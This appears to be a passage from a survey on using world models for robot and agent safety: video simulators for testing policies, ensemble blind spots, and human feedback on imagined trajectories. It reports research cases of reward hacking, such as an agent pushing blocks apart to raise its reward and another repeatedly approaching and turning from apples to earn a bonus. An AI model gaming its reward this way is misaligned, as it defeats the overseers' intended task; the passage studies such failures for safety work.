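*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) therefore drops both the penalty and the fixed short horizon. Its method ends an imagined trajectory only when the ensemble's disagreement passes a threshold, which typically allows 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, and set new records on 7. Versions with short horizons failed because they severely overestimated values.

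Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, also stop a trajectory when many small uncertainties have added up. They describe a small unicycle robot that learned to race this way while engineers retrained its model on new data from each round of driving. After 11 minutes of real driving, it substantially outperformed a conventional planning controller. The same cut-off could show an overseer where a forecast stops being reliable.

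Fresh data corrects a world model in the situations the current policy reaches. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a robot policy trained inside a video model learned to move in front of a cube instead of grasping it, because the model was inaccurate about such near misses. After the researchers retrained the model with more near misses in its data, the policy's grasps became significantly more precise. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes another system, WoVR, that updates the world model and the policy together so that the model keeps up with the policy's changing behaviour.

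Better models also make imagined practice more useful. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) reports that this practice raised a robot policy's success on one set of tasks by 0.8 percent with the least accurate model and by 13.8 and 33.4 percent with two improved ones.

Gathering new data means letting a robot act on its model's mistakes, which is unacceptable if a mistake could injure someone. Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead correct the model with judgements about which of two trajectories generated by the model is more realistic. In 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 judgements raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. A program with access to the true dynamics supplied the judgements, so people might do less well.

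*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* concludes that none of the existing remedies eliminates compounding errors.

### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement within an ensemble reveals only the errors that its members don't share. If the loading door never opened in the training data, every member may confidently predict that it will stay shut. The members can also share a camera with a blind spot, or a design too simple for the environment. Frauenknecht and colleagues' method assumes that the models have enough capacity and that the ensemble has no systematic bias where its members agree.

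Suppose that, for the robot's 100 equally good routes, each prediction's error has a part that all models share, with a standard deviation of 3, and a part specific to each model, with a standard deviation of 4. Together they give the original standard deviation of 5. Averaging ten models reduces the chosen route's overrating from 12.5 points to 8.2. Even an unlimited number of models would leave 7.5, and their disagreement would not reveal it because it comes from the error they share.

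A penalty for disagreement may even steer the planner towards errors that all the models share, since those are not penalised. Low disagreement about a forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecast is right. Bhamidipaty and colleagues' method has the same weakness, because it uses disagreement to choose which situations to ask people about, so they would seldom see a mistake that all the models make.

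Bhamidipaty and colleagues also cite a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving. More copies of the same model would probably not have helped if none represented the space under the car. A sensor there could have helped, because its errors would not depend on what the models had learned.

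## Video world models as simulators that people can watch

An agent's own world model can have the same blind spots as the agent, so a safety team may prefer to test the agent in a separate world model. Several companies now build world models that generate video, and developers have begun to use them for such tests. Anyone can watch the video and see a robot knock over a glass, but a video that is easy to understand can still show the wrong outcome or leave out an important hazard.

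### Frames and actions in, new frames out

An action-conditioned video model samples the next frames from a distribution that depends on recent frames x and the agent's actions a:

xₜ₊₁, …, xₜ₊ₖ ~ p( · | xₜ₋ₘ, …, xₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁)

Here m sets how far back the model looks, and k is the number of frames it produces at once. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, built such a model at Google DeepMind. They took Veo 2, the company's text-to-video generator, and trained it further on recordings of robots. A test of a robot policy runs in a loop:

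1. The policy receives a picture from each of the robot's four cameras and chooses its movements for the next second, as 50 successive commands.
2. The video model starts from random noise in a compressed latent space. A transformer removes the noise step by step, guided by the current pictures and the robot poses that the policy has commanded.
3. The model turns the result into new pictures for all four cameras.
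4. The policy receives these pictures as if they came from real cameras, and chooses its next movements.

As in other world models, small errors accumulate from round to round. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O’Shei, 2026) describes how these errors can turn an intended grip into visual noise. One remedy is to train the model on histories it generated itself, so that it learns to continue from imperfect frames.

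A model of this kind may also lose track of whatever leaves the frame. Oasis, a 2024 imitation of Minecraft, generated each frame from the previous one. Willison (2024) noted that a player who looked up at the sky and back down saw a new world. GameNGen, a video model of Doom, lost the positions of unseen enemies and the player's ammunition count after a few seconds, according to heise online's *Genie 3*. In a simulated warehouse, a trolley that rolls behind a rack might never reappear.

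### The leading systems in late 2026

Google announced Genie 4 on October 28, 2026, and at first gave access only to selected testers, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*. Some subscribers and developers can now use it too. A user describes a world in words or supplies a picture, then moves through the world and changes events while it runs. Google DeepMind's page *Genie 4* lists limits that matter for testing. The model supports about a minute of continuous interaction, objects can drift or change over time, and interactions between several independent agents remain hard to model accurately.

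Waymo (2026) adapted the previous version, Genie 3, to test its driverless cars. The Waymo World Model generates camera images together with lidar data, the laser distance measurements that the cars also use. Engineers can specify the car's route, the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or describe a scene in words. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. The announcement shows many examples but gives no figures comparing simulated drives with real ones.

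On November 5, NVIDIA (2026) released models for interactive simulation in its Cosmos 3 family, with weights that anyone can download. One, Sim-Bimanual, predicts video directly from a robot's controls (59 joint values). Another, Sim-Transfer, uses a conventional simulator for the physics, including contacts and distances, and a neural network only to turn the result into realistic camera images. O'Shei considers the second approach far more reliable for testing robot policies.

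Sim-Transfer is also easier to audit. If the simulated robot touches a worker, the physics engine records the contact, so an auditor doesn't have to infer it from the pixels. But engineers must first build the scene in the conventional simulator, and such simulators struggle with liquids and soft materials. A purely learned simulator avoids that work, but Wang and colleagues point out that its validity depends on its training data and on how well it generalises, whereas a physics simulator can have explicit assumptions that an engineer can check.

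### What a robot would do and what it expects

People can easily confuse a video from an outside simulator with one decoded from an agent's own world model, such as Dreamer's. The simulator's video shows what the agent would do in a situation the testers choose, while the decoded video shows what the agent's model predicts.

Suppose testers want to know how the warehouse robot behaves when a worker steps out of the loading door. In the outside simulator, they make the worker appear and watch whether the robot brakes. A video decoded from the robot's own model at the same fork might show an empty aisle, because that model assigns a low probability to a worker appearing. The two videos could differ without either being wrong. If the robot plans at decision time, the empty aisle helps explain why it chose that route, and the simulator video shows how it responds when that prediction is wrong.

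The outside simulator reveals little about why the agent acts as it does. In one of Choromanski and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand on the way. The policy may have failed to detect the hand, or detected it without taking it into account, and the video would look the same either way. The policy might not even contain a world model, since the simulator needs only the policy's commands.

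Some demonstrations fit neither category. In a robotics experiment on Google DeepMind's page, the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon writes a multi-step plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the video. If a caption describes placing a crate on a shelf, Genie 4 could illustrate the plan by drawing the crate on the shelf, whether or not the robot's motor commands would have put it there. This problem did not arise when DeepMind earlier tested its agent SIMA inside Genie 3, because the simulation responded only to the agent's actions and had no information about its goals, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*.

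### Simulated and real success rates

Choromanski and colleagues checked their simulator against more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. They tested eight versions of a robot policy on five tabletop tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They varied the object positions, backgrounds and wording of the instructions, which gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction. For each combination, they started the video model from the first real camera images and let the policy act for eight seconds. People then watched the videos and marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

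The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones but were too low.

The researchers measured the quality of the ranking with the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[the simulator orders i and j wrongly]

Here n is the number of policies and Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i. For each policy, the measure finds the most serious ranking mistake involving it, and then takes the average. A score of 0 means a perfect ranking. They also computed the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the predicted rates lie exactly on a rising straight line against the real ones. Neither measure penalises a simulator for being too pessimistic about every policy, as an invented example shows:

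| Policy | Real success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 30% |

The simulator wrongly ranks C above B, which counts as an error of 10 percentage points for each, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 3, or about 0.07. The correlation is 0.87, but the predictions are 28 points too low on average. A developer could safely use this simulator to pick out policy A, but not to decide whether A is reliable enough to deploy.

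The real study produced similar scores in a harder test. The researchers used an image editor to change the starting pictures, adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then rebuilt these scenes on real tables as closely as they could. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance least and the unfamiliar objects most. The MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86, though the correlation is imprecise because there were only a handful of conditions. The predicted success rates were again too low.

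Unlike a success rate alone, the videos also showed how the policy failed and therefore what developers needed to fix. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot reached for a banana, and it made the same kind of mistake in many of its failures with unfamiliar objects.

A simulator that underestimates how often a robot succeeds can also underestimate how often it causes harm. If the simulated gripper keeps dropping a knife that the real one would hold, the simulated robot never carries the knife past anyone's hand. An overseer can't infer from a known bias in success rates whether the simulator overestimates or underestimates accidents, so an overseer who cares about injuries needs to compare simulated injuries or near misses with real ones.

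### Convincing pictures of wrong physics

Choromanski and colleagues published an example of their simulator failing, in which an object appears out of nowhere while the gripper handles another. They report that contact, particularly with small objects, remains difficult to simulate. A viewer would notice an object suddenly appearing on the table, but many errors in dynamics produce video that looks normal.

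Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 2 metres per second when a worker steps out 0.9 metres ahead. The real robot slows by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs v²/2a = 4/4 = 1 metre to stop, and it hits the worker at about 0.6 metres per second. In the video, the robot slows slightly too quickly, by 2.5 metres per second every second, so it stops after 0.8 metres, 10 centimetres from the worker. The video can get this wrong even if the shadows, the reflections on the floor and the worker's startled step back are all perfect.

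Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a comparison that matters for safety, such as which plan is safest or whether a plan is acceptable. The braking error is decision-critical. A wrong reflection on the floor usually isn't, but it may spoil the picture more, so general measures of picture quality can rate the video with the braking error above the one with the wrong reflection.

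Realism may even remove a useful warning. Waymo compares its model with older methods that rebuild a recorded scene in three dimensions. Those reconstructions visibly break down when a simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because no camera recorded the scene from there. The Waymo World Model fills the gap with realistic detail, so an engineer watching the video can't tell which parts of the street come from a recording and which the model generated.

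The same applies to events. Waymo's engineers can replay a real encounter in which the car gave way and ask whether it could safely have gone first. Oh distinguishes questions like this, about how a past event would have turned out if someone had acted differently, from questions about the effects of a future action. An exact answer depends on how the other driver would have reacted on that occasion, which the recording doesn't show. The model can generate a plausible reaction, and repeated runs could generate different ones.

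Challenging a simulator's dynamics is a better test than watching its video. Lu and colleagues did this with simpler video of Pong, where imagined games looked consistent until an unfamiliar policy played in them and the ball disappeared. For a robot, testers could start the simulator and the real machine from the same scene, send both the same commands, and compare where each object ends up. Comparing success rates is a weaker check, because if the real and simulated robots each succeed in 60 of 100 scenes, they may agree on the outcome in as few as 20.

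### Hazards missing from the footage

Rare hazards are one of the main reasons to use a simulator, but they appear least often in training footage. Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, but a simulator trained only on their recordings would have little basis for simulating a tornado. To fill such gaps, Waymo relies on Genie 3, which was trained on a much broader range of video, and shows simulations of a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant on the road.

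Broad training helps a model show what rare things such as elephants look like, but it may help less with how they interact with a car. A model can learn from videos how elephants walk without ever having seen one react to a driverless car. The simulated lidar is even less directly supported by evidence, because the model uses what it learned from ordinary video to generate lidar measurements of scenes that Waymo's fleet never recorded. Waymo's tests of rare events can show how its software responds to an elephant if the simulated elephant is realistic enough.

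These simulations can't show how often elephants turn up in reality, because testers choose when to include them. That frequency has to come from elsewhere. Running more simulations doesn't correct the simulator's errors. If the warehouse robot passes the loading door 300 times in simulation without hitting anyone, its collision rate in that simulation is probably below 1 percent. With 3,000 passes without a collision, the limit falls to 0.1 percent. But if the simulated robot brakes better than the real one, the real collision rate could be higher than either limit.

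Someone also has to think of the hazard. Choromanski and colleagues partly automated this step by generating pairs of instructions and pictures for a tabletop robot. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, then kept only pairs with a real hazard and some ambiguity, where neither the picture nor the instruction alone was enough to work out what was safe. This process produced the test with the red block and another in which the robot closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it.

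The researchers rebuilt both situations with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes. This is good evidence that the simulator can reveal real dangers before anyone is at risk. It doesn't show how many dangers the simulator misses, because measuring that would require real tests of scenes in which the simulated robot behaved well.

### Evaluators related to the agent

A simulator and the agent it tests can share errors if they learned from the same data, just as members of an ensemble can. Suppose a robot fails to react to loose plastic wrap on the floor in 5 percent of scenes, and the simulator fails to show the wheels catching on the wrap in 5 percent of scenes. If these faults are independent, the simulator hides the robot's mistake in only 0.25 percent of scenes. If both faults have the same cause, such as a lack of training footage with plastic wrap, the simulator could hide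 all of the robot's mistakes.

Shared weights can have the same effect. *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's paper on the model family, lists a robot policy alongside the video generators. A developer who tests that policy inside a Cosmos 3 video model should expect the two to miss some of the same things. The release also includes synthetic scenes of warehouse work, and a policy and a simulator that both train on those scenes could learn the same errors. Wang and colleagues warn of shared failures of this sort in systems that combine prediction with action or evaluation, though they don't measure how often these occur.

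Google DeepMind's robot study has some of this overlap. The tested policies were Gemini Robotics models, and other Gemini models edited the starting pictures, filtered the hazards and wrote captions for Veo's training videos. The ordinary test scenes resembled the training data of both the policies and the simulator. The study also had two more independent checks, since people judged the videos and real robots repeated the tests. The researchers plan to automate the judging with models that interpret images. That would make testing cheaper, but it would also remove a check unless the judging model has different weaknesses from the policy and the simulator.

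### What a simulator can leave out

Detailed simulation takes a lot of computation, so developers look for ways to simplify it. The new Cosmos models remove noise in only four steps, and Waymo uses a more efficient version of its model for long scenes. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies mathematically how far a tester can simplify a world model without changing the test.

They start from the agent's interface, the probability of every sequence of outcomes y given every sequence of actions a:

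p(y₀, …, yₜ | a₀, …, aₜ)

No agent, however capable, can tell apart two world models that produce the same interface. A tester can therefore use any model that produces that interface, though no single one is best for every purpose. Each can be written as a machine with hidden states that uses the current state s and action a to draw an outcome y and a next state s′ with probability κ(y, s′ | a, s).

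The obvious way to shrink a model is to merge states that behave alike. Two states can merge if every action gives the same outcome probabilities in both, and the same probabilities of moving to each group of merged states. For example, if the colour of a crate never affects what the robot senses, the simulator doesn't need to record it. Merging doesn't always produce the smallest possible model, because a state can also be redundant if its predictions combine those of several other states.

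A tester can remove this remaining redundancy by allowing negative "probabilities". Three hidden states might have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3, which still add up to 1. The model still gives correct, ordinary probabilities for everything the agent observes. But nobody can sample a history of its hidden states, because an event can't happen with a probability of −0.3. An auditor therefore can't learn from the model what was happening in the simulated warehouse when the robot turned left. Rosas and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability.

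**Models of what an agent can learn.** A tester who wants to know what the agent could have worked out needs a different model, one that groups together all histories that lead to the same predictions for every possible future sequence of actions. Rosas and colleagues call this model the ε-transducer and prove that it is the smallest model that uses only information from the past. Merging equivalent states in any other model of that kind produces the ε-transducer.

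It can still be much larger than a model built only for simulation. Suppose a worker either is or isn't standing behind the loading door, and the robot has a noisy microphone. Two states are enough to simulate this. But the robot's estimate of the probability that a worker is there might start at 10 percent, then rise to 31 percent after one suspicious sound and 64 percent after a second. Each estimate leads to different predictions, so each needs its own state. Researchers could use a list of these states to decide what to look for in an agent's activations.

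**Models that run backwards.** An investigator may want to work backwards from a simulated accident to see how it came about. Some world models can run in reverse while producing the same interface, but only if the agent's other actions give no further information about the previous state once the next state and the action that led to it are known. This condition is strict. When it fails, an investigator can still use later observations to estimate the probabilities of different starting states.

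These results concern models that reproduce the interface exactly, whereas current video models only approximate it. The simplified models also preserve only the outcomes that the tester includes in the interface. Merging states may combine a blocked fire exit with an open one, as MuZero's training can, if the difference never affects what the robot senses. The smaller simulator still tests the robot's behaviour perfectly, but it no longer represents the harm of blocking the exit. To preserve that harm, the tester has to add the state of the exit to the recorded outcomes before simplifying the model, even though the robot can't observe it.

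## Human feedback on imagined behaviour

Developers can use a world model's videos to train an agent as well as to test it. An agent that learns by trial and error finds out that a cliff is dangerous by driving off it. If a world model generates a video of the drive instead, a person can watch it and mark it as unsafe. The person only has to recognise dangers on screen, without having to foresee them all or write formulas for them. Developers can then train the agent to stay away from cliffs using a reward model, a network trained to predict the scores people would give. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) developed a method of this kind, called ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*.

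### How ReQueST works

1. The software takes random actions in the real environment and trains a generative model on the results. The model gives a probability for any trajectory τ, made up of states s and actions a:

   p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) · Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

2. The software searches for the trajectory that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ). J estimates how informative a person's label would be, and the second term favours realistic trajectories. The constant λ sets the balance.
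3. A person labels each step of the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. An ensemble of four classifiers learns to predict the labels. The reward for a step is the sum of the three label probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed number of points for that label.
5. After enough rounds of steps 2 to 4 to satisfy the person, the agent plans at decision time. It searches the world model for the actions with the highest predicted reward.

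ReQueST runs the search in step 2 with four versions of J, which produced very different videos in a car-racing game:

| What the search maximises | Why a label would help | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between classifiers | The label is likely to change the reward model | Drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | The reward model may be rating bad behaviour highly | Drives down the road and takes a turn |
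| Predicted penalty | Unsafe states are rare in ordinary data | Leaves the road as fast as possible |
| Difference from earlier trajectories | Nobody has labelled anything similar | Stands still |

Searching for high predicted reward makes model exploitation useful to the overseer, because it shows a person the reward model's mistakes before the agent acts on them.

Designers decide how much risk the agent should take when they assign points to people's labels. In a navigation task, Reddy and colleagues gave 1 point for a good step and −10 for an unsafe one. In the racing game, they gave 10 for a good step and −1 for an unsafe one so that the car wouldn't be too cautious. A step that the classifiers rate as 70 percent likely to be good, 20 percent neutral and 10 percent unsafe has a reward of −0.3 with the first set of points and 6.9 with the second. A planner would therefore stand still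 with the first set and take the step with the second.

### A trap the agent had never entered

The navigation task takes place on a square with a goal near one corner and a trap near the opposite corner. The agent starts near the goal in training and near the trap in the test. ReQueST's reward model learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, although the agent had never visited one, and the agent then avoided the trap every time. Two comparison methods used labels only on trajectories from the training environment. They recognised no unsafe states, and their agents ended up in the trap 75 percent of the time.

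This result is only weak evidence about learned world models, however. The researchers wrote the dynamics by hand, and each query could place the agent anywhere on the map, including in the trap. They had also designed the task so that the comparison methods would rarely encounter the trap. When the test started from the same place as training, ReQueST did no better than those methods. Programs that knew the true rewards supplied the labels, so the experiments also didn't test whether people could judge the videos.

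The racing game is a better test because its world model learned from images. ReQueST again beat both comparison methods, and removing the searches for predicted penalties reduced its performance most. When the search could depart from the learned dynamics, it produced trajectories that were hard to understand, so the researchers made every query follow the dynamics exactly. This is a drawback if the agent will later face unfamiliar situations, since the most informative queries may then be ones to which the world model assigns low probability.

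### Human labels in a 3D world

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. Their agent collects apples in a 3D arena and sees only the view from its own position. Two apples are in the open and one is behind a gate. In one version of the task, the agent can fall off the edge of the arena.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the world model, with instructions not to fall off. Contractors spent another 10 hours judging imagined videos. They drew a curve under each video to show how well the agent was doing at every moment, rather than choosing labels. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped straight to the minimum when the agent came too close to the edge. The finished agent imagined 128 random action sequences at a time, carried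 out the first half of the best one and then planned again.

An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) fell more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned to avoid the edge. ReQueST training had 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on arena size, and all of them were contractors' mistakes during exploration. The ReQueST agent performed somewhat less well, eating two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent ate all three.

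Rahtz and colleagues then removed every trajectory with a fall from the exploration data, retrained the world model and collected new judgements. The agent's safety did not change significantly, so the world model did not need to predict falls accurately. This was probably because the contractors had marked the area near the edge as unsafe, and the model could simulate that area after training only on trajectories without falls.

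Some dangers have no border region between safe and unsafe states. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to broken is almost instantaneous. To label the breakage, a person would need to see a believable video of it, so the world model would have to predict an event missing from its data. Practice with plastic cups might help if the model generalises from them.

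A second version of the task tested reward tampering. The distance between two blocks determined the ordinary agent's reward, and this agent learned to push them apart instead of collecting apples. ReQueST was the only method that learned the task, partly because its reward came from the reward model, so moving the blocks couldn't increase it.

The contractors' curves rewarded the agent for being near an apple but gave it no reason to eat it, so the researchers added a bonus for a high predicted reward followed by a sudden drop. The drop was meant to show that the apple had disappeared because the agent ate it. But the agent sometimes earned the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away, which it could do repeatedly.

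Rahtz and colleagues could not reliably catch such behaviour by running the finished agent inside the world model, because the imagined scenes didn't stay coherent for a whole episode or match the real arena closely enough. They instead chose the reward model's settings based on how well the agent did in the arena itself, which they acknowledge would not be an option in the real world.

### When the hazard is missing from the video

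In Rahtz and colleagues' agent, the reward model scores the same decoded pictures that people judge. People can therefore read the predictions that the agent uses, which is unusual among the agents described so far. (In Reddy and colleagues' racing game, the reward model takes the latent state as input instead.) But if the pictures leave out a hazard, both the human judgement and the plan will miss it.

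Suppose the warehouse robot's world model leaves out the trolley it pushes in front of the fire exit. The labeller sees a clear exit and marks the route as good, which trains the reward model to score it highly. When the planner later imagines the same route, the trolley is missing again, and the reward model gives the route a high score. More such labels would only make the reward model more confident. ReQueST's searches don't solve the problem, because they can only find trajectories the world model can generate.

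A blurred hazard can be almost as bad. In the imagined arena, apples flickered in and out of view, and whole scenes sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Contractors were told to give −10 near the edge but 0 when the video was too blurry to follow, the same score as for looking at a wall. If the picture breaks up just as the agent reaches something dangerous, the label is therefore neutral.

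The world model also generated hazards that weren't there. If the blocks were out of sight at the start, it put them in arbitrary places, so the researchers had the agent start where it could see them. A warehouse operator couldn't rely on this fix, because they can't ensure that every hazard is in view when a robot sets off.

People can miss dangers even in an accurate video. *SafeStage* (2026), a safety benchmark for robots, compared its automatic evaluators with human judgements of 240 rendered videos. The evaluators flagged 98.8 percent of the videos that people had called unsafe, but *SafeStage* treats the human labels only as a visual check because brief contacts and clearances that are slightly too small are hard to see. Rahtz and colleagues raise a more serious version of this problem, in which a future AI system tampers with something in a way that people can't recognise as tampering.

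Judging imagined behaviour takes less human time than the world model, which accounted for 94 percent of the hours in the apple experiment. The agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 of the 700 curves. Asking people to correct the world model itself takes far more judgements. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained simple world models from scratch on judgements of which trajectory was more realistic, and needed about a million judgements to match 1,000 observed transitions. At five seconds each, these would take one person nearly 1,400 hours.

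Automatic judges could save some of this time, but people still have to check them. *WorldPhy* (2026), for example, compares its automatic scores for the physical plausibility of robot videos with people's preferences on sets of 50 video pairs.

### Robots and cars

Researchers have since applied parts of this method to real robots and driving data, but no one appears to have scaled up the complete ReQueST loop for safety.

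Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) did something similar with robots in *Ctrl-World*. They trained a video model on about 95,000 recordings of a robot arm and let an existing robot policy act inside it. For each task they generated 400 imagined attempts, and people picked out 25 to 50 successful ones. Training the policy on these attempts raised its success rate with unfamiliar objects and instructions from 38.7 to 83.4 percent.

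People judged whether the robot had done the task, not whether it had done it safely. The video model was apparently accurate enough to improve the policy by showing whether the robot was reaching for the right object. But it was imprecise about collisions and sliding objects, and safety labels often depend on that kind of contact. Guo and colleagues don't expect the model to be accurate enough to improve the robot's physical skill on familiar instructions.

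Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, measured how much worse a reward model performs when given imagined videos instead of real ones. They trained reward models to pick the best of five short action sequences, each lasting at most 0.4 seconds. To determine the correct answers without human labelling, they had a simulated robot carry out the actions and measured task progress, handling, abnormal contact and other features.

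| What the reward model receives | Best sequence chosen |
|---|---|
| Starting image, instruction and actions | 29.95% |
| The same, plus an imagined video | 33.07% |
| The same, plus a recorded video | 50.52% |

The imagined video provided only about 15 percent of the improvement that the recording did. Kong and colleagues added an auditor network that predicts when the reward model is overrating a sequence, which raised the final robot policy's success rate by 1.47 percentage points.

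In other projects, people correct the robot's behaviour instead of scoring it. In *Hi-WM*, a person takes over inside the world model when an imagined attempt starts to go wrong, and can return to an earlier moment to try several corrections. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) collects all corrections on the real robot, because errors built up too quickly when its model predicted several steps of a robot hand's movements. The paper also warns that a person's decision to take over reflects habit and attention as well as danger.

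*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) uses an augmented display to show the robot's proposed movement in the real workspace, so a person can take over before the robot makes it. The rejected plan and the correction then form a training pair. The display doesn't show the movement's effects, so the person has to predict them. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) extends each correction to the states that the agent was forecast to reach next, but its method has been tested only in simulation.

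*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 rare driving situations, such as animals or debris on the road. For part of the dataset, trained raters scored three possible five-second paths per situation from 0 to 10. At least one driving model, Poutine, was then trained with a score based on these ratings as its reward. This is the largest use of human judgements on hypothetical behaviour among these projects, but no world model generates the consequences. Raters judge each path against the recorded movements of other road users, so a cyclist who would have swerved to avoid the car still rides straight ahead.

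The scoring rules also limit what a driving model can learn about danger. Raters deduct two points for a safety violation, the same as for an unnecessary braking manoeuvre plus an inefficient one, although they can deduct more for combined faults. The score used for training never falls below 4, so a path that closely follows one rated 1 can receive the same reward as a harmless path that resembles none of the three rated paths.

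Generated video of accidents now exists too, mostly to test whether AI models detect danger. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) contains 438 generated household videos, with labels for when the danger becomes visible, when it becomes unavoidable and when the impact occurs. For *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), raters marked the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury. Its benchmark keeps only videos where the raters' answers had a standard deviation below one second, which excludes the cases they disagreed on most.

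*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) uses generated videos of accidents as training data. Its software edits a real picture of a robot to add a dangerous object near a person, and a language model writes a prompt for a video in which the robot causes harm. Such videos can teach a model to refuse dangerous instructions. They are less suitable for teaching a robot which movements are dangerous because, as with Genie 4's captioned plans, the text determines the outcome rather than the robot's motor commands.

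## Imagined alternatives as explanations of an agent's actions

People can also use imagined futures after an agent has acted, to ask why it acted as it did. Suppose the warehouse robot takes the main aisle on a quiet morning, and its supervisor wants to know why it didn't take the shorter cross-aisle. The supervisor could be asking any of these questions:

- What would have happened if the robot had taken the cross-aisle?
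- What would have had to be different for the robot to take the cross-aisle?
- What did the robot expect to happen?

Anyone can give an ordinary, or forward, world model an action that the agent rejected and see what the model predicts would have happened. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 17 works that explain an action by the states it leads to. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) presents a method that shows the outcomes of the chosen action and a rejected one side by side. In its user studies, people understood the agent best when they also saw how each part of the reward contributed to the choice.

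### What the agent expected

If an agent plans at decision time, engineers can look up what it predicted. An agent that acts only on value estimates leaves no such record, and Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that nobody can in general reconstruct one afterwards. In their example, an agent can take either of two routes, each worth 2 points. The starting state has a value of 2 whichever route the agent expects to take, so engineers can't infer the route from the value.

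Their solution is to record the expectation during training. Whenever the software updates the value Q(s, a) of an action, it also updates a "belief map" H(s, a), which estimates how often the agent will later visit each state and take each action there. If both start at zero and follow the same update rule, then throughout training

Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[s′, a′] · R(s′, a′)

where R is the reward. Suppose the robot gives the cross-aisle a value of 10. Its belief map might show one delivery, 40 seconds of driving and 50 seconds of waiting at the loading door, which add up to 100 − 40 − 50 = 10. The supervisor would then know that the robot expected to meet someone.

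Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of games. Its belief map overestimated the risk of going bust on another card, which explained why it stopped early. Simulating the real game would not have revealed this false expectation. The equation is no longer guaranteed to hold with neural networks, but the maps were still informative in their tests.

### What would have changed the action

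A forward model takes the situation as given, so it can't find a situation in which the robot would have chosen the cross-aisle. That requires information about the policy. Singh and colleagues obtained it indirectly by adding a reverse world model to DreamerV3. They trained the reverse model on the agent's recorded experience in reverse order, to predict the previous state from the next state and the action between them. Given the action a user wanted and the state it should have led to, the reverse model generates the situation the agent should have started from.

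By Bayes' rule, a perfect reverse model would give each earlier state s the probability

p(s | s′, a) ∝ p(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s) · d(s)

where d(s) is how often the state occurred in the training data. The policy π appears because the agent's own behaviour produced those data. The model therefore favours situations in which the agent tended to take the action, but it may also draw a common situation in which the agent seldom took it. An auditor can check by giving the generated situation to the policy.

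Singh and colleagues tested these pictures on 70 people recruited online. Each person watched a simulated robot struggle with four coffee recipes, which used odd ingredients such as lava so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. For each recipe, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object, and participants had to work out what had changed. They chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw the reverse model's picture beside each snapshot.

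| What the researchers changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The people who saw the pictures also reported more trust, more satisfaction and less mental effort, and took about as long as the others.

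The researchers had deliberately overfitted the agents by training each in a single unchanging kitchen, because the experiment needed failures with a known cause. This also made the reverse model's task easier. The model had learned what the kitchen looked like before anyone changed it, so participants could find the change by comparing two pictures. A plain picture of the original kitchen might have helped as much, but no group received one. A robot trained in many different warehouses might take the cross-aisle in many situations, and a single picture would show only one of them.

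### How well people predict the agent

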